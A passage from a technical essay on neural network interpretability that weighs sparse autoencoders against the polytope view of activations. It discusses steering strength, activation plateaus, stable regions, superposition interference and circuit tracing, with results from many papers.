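Dictionaries appeal to researchers partly because every entry comes with plenty of examples. If ten entries are active on each of those 8 billion vectors, even the largest dictionary has an average of about 610,000 examples per entry. In McCann's bracket-tracking transformer, by contrast, regions in the second MLP layer averaged only 1.5 examples each, so someone trying to work out what a region means would usually have a single example.

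Researchers can also use a dictionary entry to change the model's output. When Bricken and colleagues held a feature at a high value, the model generated text that matched the feature's description. They listed other uses for a good dictionary, such as monitoring for a particular feature or showing that the model used a given property of the text to reach its answer. These uses are affordances in Conjecture's sense.

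Researchers then trained SAEs on larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia hosts written descriptions of their features. Making Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, but other researchers can use its SAEs without repeating that training.

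People were still building on both resources in 2026. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used them to study a model with 9 billion parameters. Most of their experiments took less than a day each on a single data-centre machine, and they wrote the code on a computer with a consumer graphics card. Training a new SAE is also manageable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a public software library to train theirs on 500 million tokens of text, which took about 12 hours per SAE on one graphics processor.

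There is software for regions too. SplineCam, which Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues released in 2023, computes the exact boundaries of a piecewise-linear network, including its decision boundary, on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Gaines and Bi's program can list regions without taking a slice, but only for small networks. Both programs show where the boundaries are, but users still have to find out what the regions mean.

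Someone could have built a website of labelled polytope clusters in 2022, so a lack of software does not seem to explain why polytopes failed. Recording spline codes takes almost no extra computation, and Black and colleagues clustered them with an existing algorithm. Their clusters resembled some of the later SAE features. For example, both methods found strings of DNA letters.

Researchers would have run into trouble when they tried to use a cluster to change the model. The obvious way to push an activation vector towards a cluster is to add the difference between two averages, as in the sunny duck example, and that difference is a direction. Anyone who tried to build a tool for this would have ended up working with directions. The lack of tools was therefore probably more a result of having no rule for combining regions than a separate cause.

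### High scores without a trained network

A readable list of features helps interpretability only if it describes the network and not just the text passing through it. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the weights of their transformer and training an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

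Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained SAEs on both the original and randomized models. A language model described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. The randomized models scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, but at the largest sizes their scores overlapped with those of the trained models.

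An SAE can learn interpretable directions even from a network with random weights. The word "bridge" enters the network as the same vector each time it appears, and the random weights turn that vector into a different one that is still similar across occurrences. An SAE can then learn a direction that fires on "bridge", and the description "the word bridge" will be accurate. In a control experiment that fits this explanation, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the interpretability scores fell to about chance.

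The later layers of the trained networks had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract concepts should, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The usual score did not reflect this difference. In the blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga blames automatic labelling more than SAEs. That is partly fair, but many of the labels for random networks may well be correct, and the score doesn't measure whether the network has learned anything.

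In 2022, Nanda had pointed out that even a random ReLU network has polytopes. The same objection now applies to SAE features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the weights that detect each feature. A third version let the directions move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs came close to ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for having single features that match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's output.

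This is a little less damning than it looks, because none of the SAEs was random throughout, and a direction can change substantially while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point. If a direction r starts at right angles to a real feature f, and both have length 1, it can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong match. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, which seems right.

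### Simpler methods often do better

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on two practical tasks: detecting whether a passage contains a concept, and steering, which means getting a model to include the concept in its answers. The 500 concepts for each task came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it.

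The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher rating than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which gives low ratings more weight than an ordinary average does. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

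| Method | What it uses | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | One direction, from two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | One direction, trained to classify | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | One dictionary entry | 0.695 | 0.165 |
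| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | One dictionary entry | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs did badly at both tasks, but most of the methods that beat them at detection also use directions, including difference in means, the method from the example of the duck on a sunny day. So AxBench is evidence against using SAEs to find directions, but it gives no reason to prefer regions.

Much of the problem with detection came from Neuronpedia's feature descriptions, which Wu and colleagues note lean towards particular tokens and miss broader ideas. When they instead picked the feature that best fitted some labelled examples, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

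The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered very badly. The direction view allows for this, because the best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the one to add when steering. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8). The best way to detect the first without interference is to measure along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the second, but strengthening the first still means adding (1, 0). Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar point about SAEs, whose detecting weights need not match the directions that represent features.

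AxBench also contains tentative evidence that Black and colleagues were right about the limits of feature directions. When Wu and colleagues steered harder in earlier layers, the target concept first became more prominent in the answers, then less prominent. At every layer, harder steering made the model worse at following instructions.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They matched features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of using Neuronpedia's descriptions. A good match fired on most posts with the tag and few without it. After filtering out rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, they steered with the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, the average score was close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a common way to retrain a model with little compute, though prompting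 still did better. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.59 on this model and SAEs about 0.17.

This comparison favours SAEs somewhat. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so those were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose one for each concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random Neuronpedia features, they got roughly AxBench's low score, so most of the gain seems to come from selecting better features and concepts. A dictionary contains some directions that steer well, but the published descriptions are a poor guide to finding them.

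Other groups had similar disappointments. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to classify text, and on average did worse than with ordinary logistic regression on the activations. SAEs also looked promising for finding misleading patterns and mistakes in datasets, until simpler methods did about as well. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, SAEs repeatedly looked good at first, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

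Google DeepMind's interpretability team once listed scaling up SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training prompts. Partly because of this result, the team made SAE research a lower priority. But Smith and colleagues called linear probes "really good and cheap", and a linear probe, like an SAE feature, measures along one direction.

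These results are decent evidence that many concepts can be read off along a line on fairly ordinary inputs, which counts somewhat against a strong version of the polytope view. They provide much less evidence about the range and interference claims, which concern unusual strengths and combinations of features.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can't normally check an SAE's features against the real ones, because nobody knows what the real ones are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial data, as Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had done in 2022. The new data had 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. That is 32 directions per dimension, compared with two in the 2022 data.

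In the more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four kinds of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones. The best recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, the best kind found 99.9% of them and one of the others found 3 out of 3,200.

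These data were built from directions, yet most of the SAEs missed more than nine-tenths of them. Poor SAE results on a real network are therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use directions. A good reconstruction is equally weak evidence that the SAE has found the directions the network uses.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a comparable test on real text, using a five-layer transformer trained on children's stories. They allowed only the 8 most active of the 8,192 units in each MLP layer to stay on, so the layer's output was always a sum of eight known vectors. The units were also much easier to understand. A language model's descriptions of them predicted with 87% accuracy when they would fire, compared with 61% for units in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well.

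An SAE with the right number of entries, and the right number active at once, did not recover the known vectors well. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest SAE entry was 0.465. For evenly spread vectors, 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance.

A transcoder did better, with an average of 0.709. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it also has to learn what makes each unit switch on. This result slightly supports Black and colleagues, who had argued that activations alone leave out how the layers act on them. Although it was more accurate, the transcoder still recovered a list of directions.

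Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina then trained a smaller MLP, with 1,024 ordinary units, to imitate one of these layers. Each of its units combined the jobs of about 150 units from the original, many of them unrelated, which is how superposition is supposed to produce polysemantic units. The experiment shows that this can happen in a network that handles language, though the original layer had been built from sparse parts.

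### Timing and the loss of an advocate

Conjecture gave up on polytopes in November 2022, before it had published any SAE results. Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. published theirs in the autumn of 2023. So the success of SAEs can't be why the original work on polytopes stopped. Conjecture had no further use for polytopes after describing them, and that was enough reason to stop.

The polytope paper also came out at an unlucky time. *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared the same month and named dictionary learning as one way to find features in superposition. That gave researchers a clear next experiment, while the polytope researchers weren't sure that the benefits of their idea outweighed its drawbacks. Sharkey chose to work on dictionaries. This probably mattered a good deal, because a new and difficult idea needs somebody to keep working on it, and no other group was strongly committed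 to polytopes.

The success of SAEs from late 2023 helps explain why so few people returned to polytopes. Enthusiasm for SAEs has since faded, but polytopes have gained little from it. According to agarriga, Google DeepMind's team turned to probes. Other researchers took up transcoders. If SAEs had been the only thing keeping researchers away from polytopes, more of this effort should have gone into polytopes once interest in SAEs declined.

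agarriga thinks that the reaction against SAEs has gone too far. On this view, nobody can fully understand a language model without finding its concepts, and SAEs remain the best attempt so far, even though they account for only about 80% of the variation in its activations. Sharkey's group, however, has given up on them. Its reasons were theoretical, about what concepts in a transformer are, which is also what the polytope paper had been about. This time the group started taking apart the network's weights.

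## Do feature directions fail where the polytope argument says they do?

The scaling, range and interference claims concern activations that tests on ordinary text rarely produce: vectors that are unusually long, that lie between two normal vectors, or that contain many overlapping features. Since 2024, researchers have deliberately made such vectors and measured how networks respond. Most were studying steering or superposition rather than polytopes, but their experiments are relevant to all three claims.

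### Position stored as size

In the direction view, a vector's length represents how strongly a feature is present. A network that used length to store something else would be a counterexample. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports one in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store everything they retain in a single vector. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, then repeat them in order.

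The memory vector has to record which token came in which position. The obvious way to do this with directions is to give each position its own set of dimensions. To look for such sets, Csordás and colleagues swapped the contents of a candidate set with those from another sequence and checked whether the network then repeated the edited list. This worked every time with a memory of 1,024 numbers but never with 48 or 64, although the networks with these smaller memories still repeated at least 95% of lists correctly.

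The smallest networks used the same direction for a token wherever it appeared and recorded its position by the size of the vector. Suppose "a" is (1, 0), "b" is (0, 1), and the vector at each position is a tenth of the size of the one before. The list "a, b, a" is then (1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1). Reading along the direction for "a" gives 1.01, whose decimal digits show an "a" in the first position and another in the third. Someone who read that number as the strength of a feature would wrongly conclude that there was slightly more than one unit of "a". The network outputs the largest item, receives that output as its next input, removes the item from memory and moves on to the next largest.

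Csordás and colleagues called these "onion representations". When they edited a list by adding token vectors scaled to the size learned for each position, the smallest networks repeated the edited list 83% to 87% of the time. The same edit worked about 94% of the time on the largest network, which also had separate dimensions for each position, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a network relies on size. The stronger evidence that the small networks rely on size is that the search for separate dimensions in them failed.

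This result refutes the strongest form of the direction view, in which every concept has its own direction. It gives less support to polytopes, because these networks have smooth gates and therefore no exact polytopes. The scheme also only suits lists that the network reads out in a fixed order, and it appeared only when the network was short of dimensions. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than the 64 directions that can be at right angles in 64 dimensions. Csordás and colleagues point out that language models also have to fit a huge number of features into a fairly small residual stream, but they tested no transformers.

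### Turning up one feature

For transformers, the best evidence on scale comes from steering, in which researchers add varying amounts of a feature direction to the residual stream. Steering lengthens only one component of the vector, whereas Black and colleagues lengthened the whole vector in the cougar test.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, steered eleven language models towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. As they steered harder, most tokens related to the concept became more likely, reached a peak, and then became less likely again, though a few kept becoming more likely. Steering in either direction also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, until the loss levelled off at large strengths.

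This rise and fall can happen without the direction changing its meaning. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had predicted it from a simplified model in which every token's score is a linear function of the vector, with no hidden units to switch on or off. Suppose a direction always represents joy, and each unit of steering along it adds 0, 1 and 2 to the scores for "the", "happy" and "ecstatic", which start at 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives "happy" a probability of 12% at the start. After two units, all three scores are 4, so "happy" has 33%. After five units, "ecstatic" has 95% and "happy" has fallen to 5%.

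They also proved that in a real transformer, as the steering strength grows without limit, the output comes to depend only on the steering direction and no longer on the prompt. This happens because normalisation shrinks everything else in the residual stream as the steering vector grows.

At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens were still recognisably about the concept in most cases. Steering towards joy produced "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and steering towards mathematics produced "algebra" and "Pythagorean". These lists are selective, since they include only whole words, and at some strengths the most likely token was a punctuation mark. Still, they suggest that the model loses the rest of the vector, while the direction itself, which Black and colleagues had expected to fail, mostly keeps its meaning well outside the normal range.

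Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the two effects separately in models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They paired each answer that expressed a concept with a matching answer that expressed its opposite. "Preference" was how much more likely the model was to produce the first than the second, and "utility" was how likely it was to produce either of them. Preference grew linearly at small steering strengths, then flattened out. Utility was highest with almost no steering and fell as steering got stronger. The curves had much the same shape when the researchers changed the model's weights instead of its activations.

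Their explanation is that normal activations occupy a limited part of the space and the later layers handle vectors outside it badly. They multiply the effect of a direction by a validity factor, which for steering strength m is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered vector looks most normal, while L and p control how fast validity falls as the strength moves away from m₀. With m₀ = 0, L = 100 and p = 1, the factor is 0.99 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 10 and 0.2 at 20. The formula specifies a range of validity, which Black and colleagues had complained was missing from the direction view.

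The formula usually explained more than 95% of the variation in the measured curves. But it allows different values for positive and negative steering, so the preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters, and smooth curves are not hard to fit with that many. Xu and colleagues also assumed that normal activations lie in a limited region and did not measure how far the steered vectors were from it. So the formula can describe a direction's range once someone has measured it, but can't yet predict it.

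Newer models have the same problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B's text became less coherent as uniform steering got stronger. The right strength also varies. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of steering depends on the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer, and can weaken on unfamiliar inputs.

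Rotating the vector does less damage than adding to it. The rotation changes two components but keeps their combined length, so the rest of the vector keeps its share after normalisation. In *Angular Steering* (2025), most models kept their benchmark accuracy at every rotation angle. The exception was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, which did worse between 160 and 280 degrees. The paper attributes this to interference from another feature in the same plane. The results fit the idea that much of the harm from strong steering comes from shrinking the other components' share of the vector.

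The direction view would face a more serious problem if the right direction depended on the context. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this as one of three hypotheses for why steering fails. The other two are that steering pushes activations outside their normal region and that each input needs a different steering strength. Choosing the strength better could fix those two problems, but it could not fix a direction that is wrong for the context.

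### Flat stretches and a single jump

The range claim also applies to the space between normal activations. If a feature's strength varied smoothly along its direction and later layers responded in proportion, moving a vector halfway from one prompt's activation to another's should change the output about halfway.

In GPT-2 small, feature directions don't fail where the polytope argument implies they should. In *Interim research report: Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel rotated residual stream vectors from real text in random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution had no such plateau, and the predictions began to change at smaller angles.

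Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what lies between two plateaus. For two prompts, they recorded the residual stream vectors A and B at the last token, after the first layer. They replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, ran the remaining layers each time, and measured how far the final vector had moved from its original position.

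One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "very" replaced by "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, then hardly changed again. For another pair, "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the first pair's activations lie in different stable regions and that the second pair's probably share one.

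They then ran the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. The curves were almost straight lines in untrained OLMo models and grew steadily sharper during training. This sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

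They also coloured flat slices of the residual stream according to which of three prompts the output most resembled. Before training, the colours blended smoothly into one another. During training, they separated into solid patches with narrow borders, and some patches seemed to split in two.

In the larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less, perhaps because better models make finer distinctions. Replacing the vector after the seventh layer instead of the first gave a smoother curve, though it still had a clear jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and did not explain the exception.

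### Regions of meaning are not single polytopes

Black and colleagues were looking for regions of activation space within which the network treats all activations alike, with edges where the meaning changes. Stable regions are much like that, but they seem to be far larger than polytopes. Janiak and colleagues recorded the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B and found that hundreds or thousands of them had different signs at the two ends of the path, although the output had jumped only once.

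A small example shows how this can happen. Let

y = ReLU(10x − 4.5) − ReLU(10x − 5.5)

As a network's input x goes from 0 to 1, its output y stays at 0 until x = 0.45, climbs to 1 by x = 0.55, and stays there. Two units produce the whole jump. Suppose another 1,000 units also switch in the same range, but later layers give their outputs almost no weight. The spline code then changes in 1,002 places, while the output still has two flat stretches with one jump between them. A researcher who assigned a separate meaning to each polytope would count about a thousand meanings where the network makes one distinction.

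The gate count is weaker evidence than it appears because it compares only the two ends of the path. The gates might all have switched during the jump, in which case the flat stretches could be single polytopes. Janiak and colleagues call their evidence on size indirect.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, partly filled this gap using GPT-2 Large. At each step of the path, they recorded which units had a positive output, then divided the number of switches by the distance the vector had moved. This measure of boundary density rose moderately at the jump in most layers. It did not rise anywhere for a pair of prompts without plateaus. So boundaries are more common where the meaning changes, as Black and colleagues had predicted, but they also occur elsewhere. This matches the small difference the 2022 researchers found between image classes.

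Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that the plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP layers' outputs constant along the path, but changed little when they held the attention layers' outputs constant. The plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper with every layer the vector passed through. The plateaus were almost unchanged in the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed normalisation, though that model might have inherited them from the original. The switching units that Black and colleagues wanted researchers to study therefore do create the regions, but they do so together over many layers, and no single boundary marks a region's edge.

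### Directions that run between regions

Stable regions don't rule out feature directions, and *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as compatible. A basin here is a region where several layers of the model squeeze nearby vectors closer together. The researchers moved vectors around circles, which kept their length constant, and measured how fast the output moved at each point. A barrier where the output moved quickly usually separated two vectors from real text. Pairs of artificial vectors with similar statistics generally shared one basin, with no barrier between them.

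The researchers then found the direction from English to Chinese by subtracting the average English vector from the average Chinese one. This direction crossed two basins. Vectors in one led Llama 3.1 8B to produce English tokens, and vectors in the other led it to produce Chinese. Another direction ran from a basin for complying with requests to one for refusing them. When the researchers pushed only the vector of a reply's first token into the refusal basin, a Llama model refused to explain why the sky is blue.

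If steering moves vectors between basins, it should fail when the push is too short or too long. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by choosing a separate strength for each vector, so that the vector landed where the output changed most slowly in the next basin. The table gives the share of next tokens that were still clearly not Chinese after steering, excluding ambiguous tokens such as punctuation.

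| How they chose the strength | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between the averages | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| One strength for all vectors, tuned on examples | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| A separate strength for each vector, from the basins | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| The best possible strength for each vector | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Knowing the basins' locations helped a little. On Wikipedia, it closed about 9% of the gap between one tuned strength and the best possible strengths. On other web text, which the tuned strength suited less well, it closed about 37%. This was still more practical use than anyone got from polytope boundaries in 2022, and it came from measuring the network's response directly. The method still needs a direction to push along.

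Some combinations of directions also seem to lie outside the range. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations by replacing each SAE entry active in a real vector with another that was about equally common. If any sparse sum of feature directions were a normal activation, these should have had plateaus like those of real activations, but their plateaus were weaker. Choosing replacements whose directions overlapped in the same way as the originals reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

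The direction view allows any features to appear together, so this looks like another limit that the view leaves out. But the SAE may be the cause. Many of the directions it learned may not be features that the network uses, and adding those together would give an abnormal vector even if the network's actual features could be combined freely.

### How small overlaps add up

The interference claim depends on how often overlapping features push a unit over its threshold by accident. Suppose a unit detects a feature and switches on when its total input is above 0.5. The feature is absent, but three others are present at strength 1, and each overlaps with it by 0.2. Any two of them add up to 0.4, which leaves the unit off. All three add up to 0.6 and switch it on, which someone who had checked every pair of features would not have expected.

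In a real model, the overlaps are smaller and there are many more of them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that the squared overlap between the vectors language models use to score output tokens averages about 1 divided by the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 1/64, or 0.016. If features inside the model overlap by similar amounts, and their effects are as likely to be positive as negative, then k active features of strength 1 produce noise with a typical size of √(k/4096).

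Now suppose the model has 100,000 absent features, each with a threshold of 0.5. With 50 features active, the noise is about 0.11, and it mistakenly switches on fewer than one absent feature on average. With 100 active, the noise is about 0.16 and switches on about 70. With 200 active, it is 0.22 and switches on about 1,200. Quadrupling the number of active features therefore takes interference from negligible to overwhelming. We can't tell from general arguments about superposition which of these cases a real network is in. The calculation also doesn't account for training, which can make features that often occur together overlap less.

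False signals also feed into the next layer, where they cause more interference. In 2024 Kaarel Hänni and colleagues analysed networks that compute new features in superposition as well as storing them that way. They argued on theoretical grounds that such a network has to keep removing the noise while preserving the real features. Plateaus could be a sign of this noise removal, since a network that ignores small changes would also ignore small amounts of interference.

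But plateaus alone are weak evidence. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that a model with linear features and no superposition would give the same results if it simply behaved correctly. Heimersheim and Mendel had also found that GPT-2 reacted sooner to a push towards another real activation than to a push in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found a better baseline that might explain much of the difference.

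### Does the network single out feature directions?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a more specific test. A network that corrects errors should respond to a push along one feature but not to an equally long push spread over several. So they rotated early activations towards one candidate feature, such as wealth, towards another, such as gender, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the plateau ended each time.

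They summarised the results with an exponent p. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of push along the two features, each measured as a share of the amount that ends the plateau on its own, then the plateau ends when

|x₁|^p + |x₂|^p = 1

With p = 2 this is a circle, so an even mixture of the two features ends the plateau at the same total length as either feature alone, and neither direction is special. With a larger p, the mixture needs a greater total length to end the plateau.

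In Gemma-2-9B, the average exponent was 2.42 for directions from contrasting prompts, 2.28 for common SAE entries and 2.21 for directions chosen because the model reacts strongly to them. Random directions averaged 2.03. A stricter control, averages of differences between unrelated real activations, gave 2.05. Directions from contrasting prompts also had exponents above 2 in five other models. When the researchers gradually rotated the candidate features towards random directions, the exponent fell steadily towards 2.

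The effect is small for a single pair. At p = 2.3, a push along an even mixture of two features has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3) ≈ 1.05 times as far as a push along one feature. If the same rule held for an even mixture of 100 features, the push would have to go about 1.35 times as far. So this kind of filter would mostly suppress noise spread thinly over many features, which is what interference usually looks like.

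An exponent above 2 matters for superposition because at p = 2 the network's sensitivity depends on a single matrix, which can single out at most as many independent directions as the space has dimensions. Superposition requires more feature directions than that. In a small artificial network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 for the true feature directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions that matched them moderately well (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The exponents in language models could therefore be low because the candidate directions are slightly wrong.

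This is decent evidence that several language models treat some directions as special, which supports the direction view over a purely region-based one. It doesn't show that the correction is good enough to make interference harmless. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also accept that plateaus might come not from features but from a general robustness that pulls abnormal vectors back towards normal ones. Their early attempts to find new features by searching for high exponents found directions that didn't behave like features.

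Researchers haven't even settled when small networks compute in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a much-studied example, a network with 50 units that has to compute 100 functions. Later work argued that the standard version mostly exploits a term that mixes the features together, and doesn't compute in superposition. Training the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors, instead of the square, produced a version that does. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total when squared, but when raised to the fourth power, the hundred small errors total only a hundredth as much as the large one. Minimising the fourth power therefore favours many small errors over a few large ones.

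### Explanations that hold for one prompt

Interpretability researchers who use directions have also had to deal with nonlinearity. In Anthropic's circuit tracing method, published in 2025, they replace a model's MLP layers with a kind of transcoder whose features they can label. Then, as Golden did, they hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed at their values for one prompt. With these fixed, each active feature adds a fixed multiple of its strength to the inputs of later features. Researchers can then draw a graph whose arrows show how much each feature contributed to other features and to the model's answer.

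The graph is valid only for that prompt. Suppose a feature is active at strength 4 on an earlier token, and the weight connecting it to a later feature is 1. If the attention weight on that token is 0.75 and the normalisation divisor is 2, the first feature contributes 4 × 1 × 0.75 / 2 = 1.5. On another prompt, with an attention weight of 0.1 and a divisor of 4, it contributes 0.1, so the connection is 15 times weaker even though the features and the network's weights are the same.

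Researchers have to redraw a circuit-tracing graph for every prompt, which suggests Black and colleagues were right that a perfect dictionary wouldn't, in general, show what the next layers will do. But they also thought researchers would need different directions in different parts of the space. Circuit tracing uses one dictionary for all prompts, and only the connections are local. They are local partly for a different reason from the one Black and colleagues gave. Attention and normalisation change the connections even when no unit switches, so the set of inputs for which a graph holds is not a polytope.

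Researchers want a single list of connections between features that holds for every prompt. One way to make it is to leave out attention and measure how much the direction one feature writes overlaps with the direction another reads. In superposition, though, nearly all directions overlap a little, so nearly all features appear to be connected. Anthropic researchers call the connections that serve no purpose interference weights, and in 2025 Chris Olah and two colleagues published a toy model of them.

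Suppose the output direction of a "Pythagorean" feature happens to overlap by 0.3 with the input direction of a "guitar chord" feature. This looks like a real connection of strength 0.3. But if the two features never appear together, it has no effect, and training doesn't push the network to remove it. To tell whether this is the case, researchers need to know which combinations of features occur in practice, not just the weights and directions. Even a global description of the network therefore depends on the range of activations it normally receives.

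### Answered, reduced or open

The evidence supports only a weaker version of the scaling claim. Magnitude can encode something other than a feature's strength, but the clear example comes from small recurrent networks with limited capacity. In transformers, a strengthened direction seems to keep most of its meaning while the rest of the vector loses influence, so people who use steering need a limit on strength more than a new unit of description.

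The polytope argument's claim about where feature directions fail is still unresolved. Black and colleagues were right that directions have limits and that the direction view doesn't specify them. Researchers can now find some of these limits by experiment, one direction or one pair of prompts at a time, but neither a list of directions nor a count of polytope boundaries predicts where they will be.

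The interference claim is also unresolved, for much the same reason as in 2022. Models appear to suppress some interference, but nobody has measured how much remains on ordinary text. A dictionary of true features would make that measurement possible, but errors in the available dictionaries are hard to tell apart from interference in the model.

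## Later methods that use regions, curves or weights

Someone can agree with Black and colleagues' criticisms of directions without adopting polytopes. Since 2025, researchers have tried describing layers with clusters of activations, a cell for each possible next token, curved surfaces and pieces of the weights. Most of this work started from problems with SAEs rather than from the polytope paper, but it bears on Black and colleagues' assumptions that a good description of a network has to be local and that the switching of the network's own units shows where each local description applies.

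### Sparse autoencoders also divide the space

An SAE's encoder is a layer of ReLU units, so a large dictionary divides activation space into polytopes. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out how this affects which concepts an SAE can find. They call the set of activations on which a dictionary entry is active its receptive field. An entry can have a single meaning only if its receptive field matches the region that its concept occupies, so choosing an encoder means assuming a shape for concepts.

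With a ReLU encoder, every receptive field is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a hyperplane. Suppose five concepts form clusters in a plane, four at (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3) and the fifth at the origin. A straight line can separate any one of the outer clusters from the rest. But every half-plane that contains the middle cluster also contains at least two of the others, so no entry can be active only on the middle concept. JumpReLU SAEs, whose entries jump from zero at a learned threshold, have the same limitation. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest entries on each input, which gives it pyramid-shaped receptive fields that separate concepts by angle. But it uses the same number of entries for every input, whether the concept is simple or complicated.

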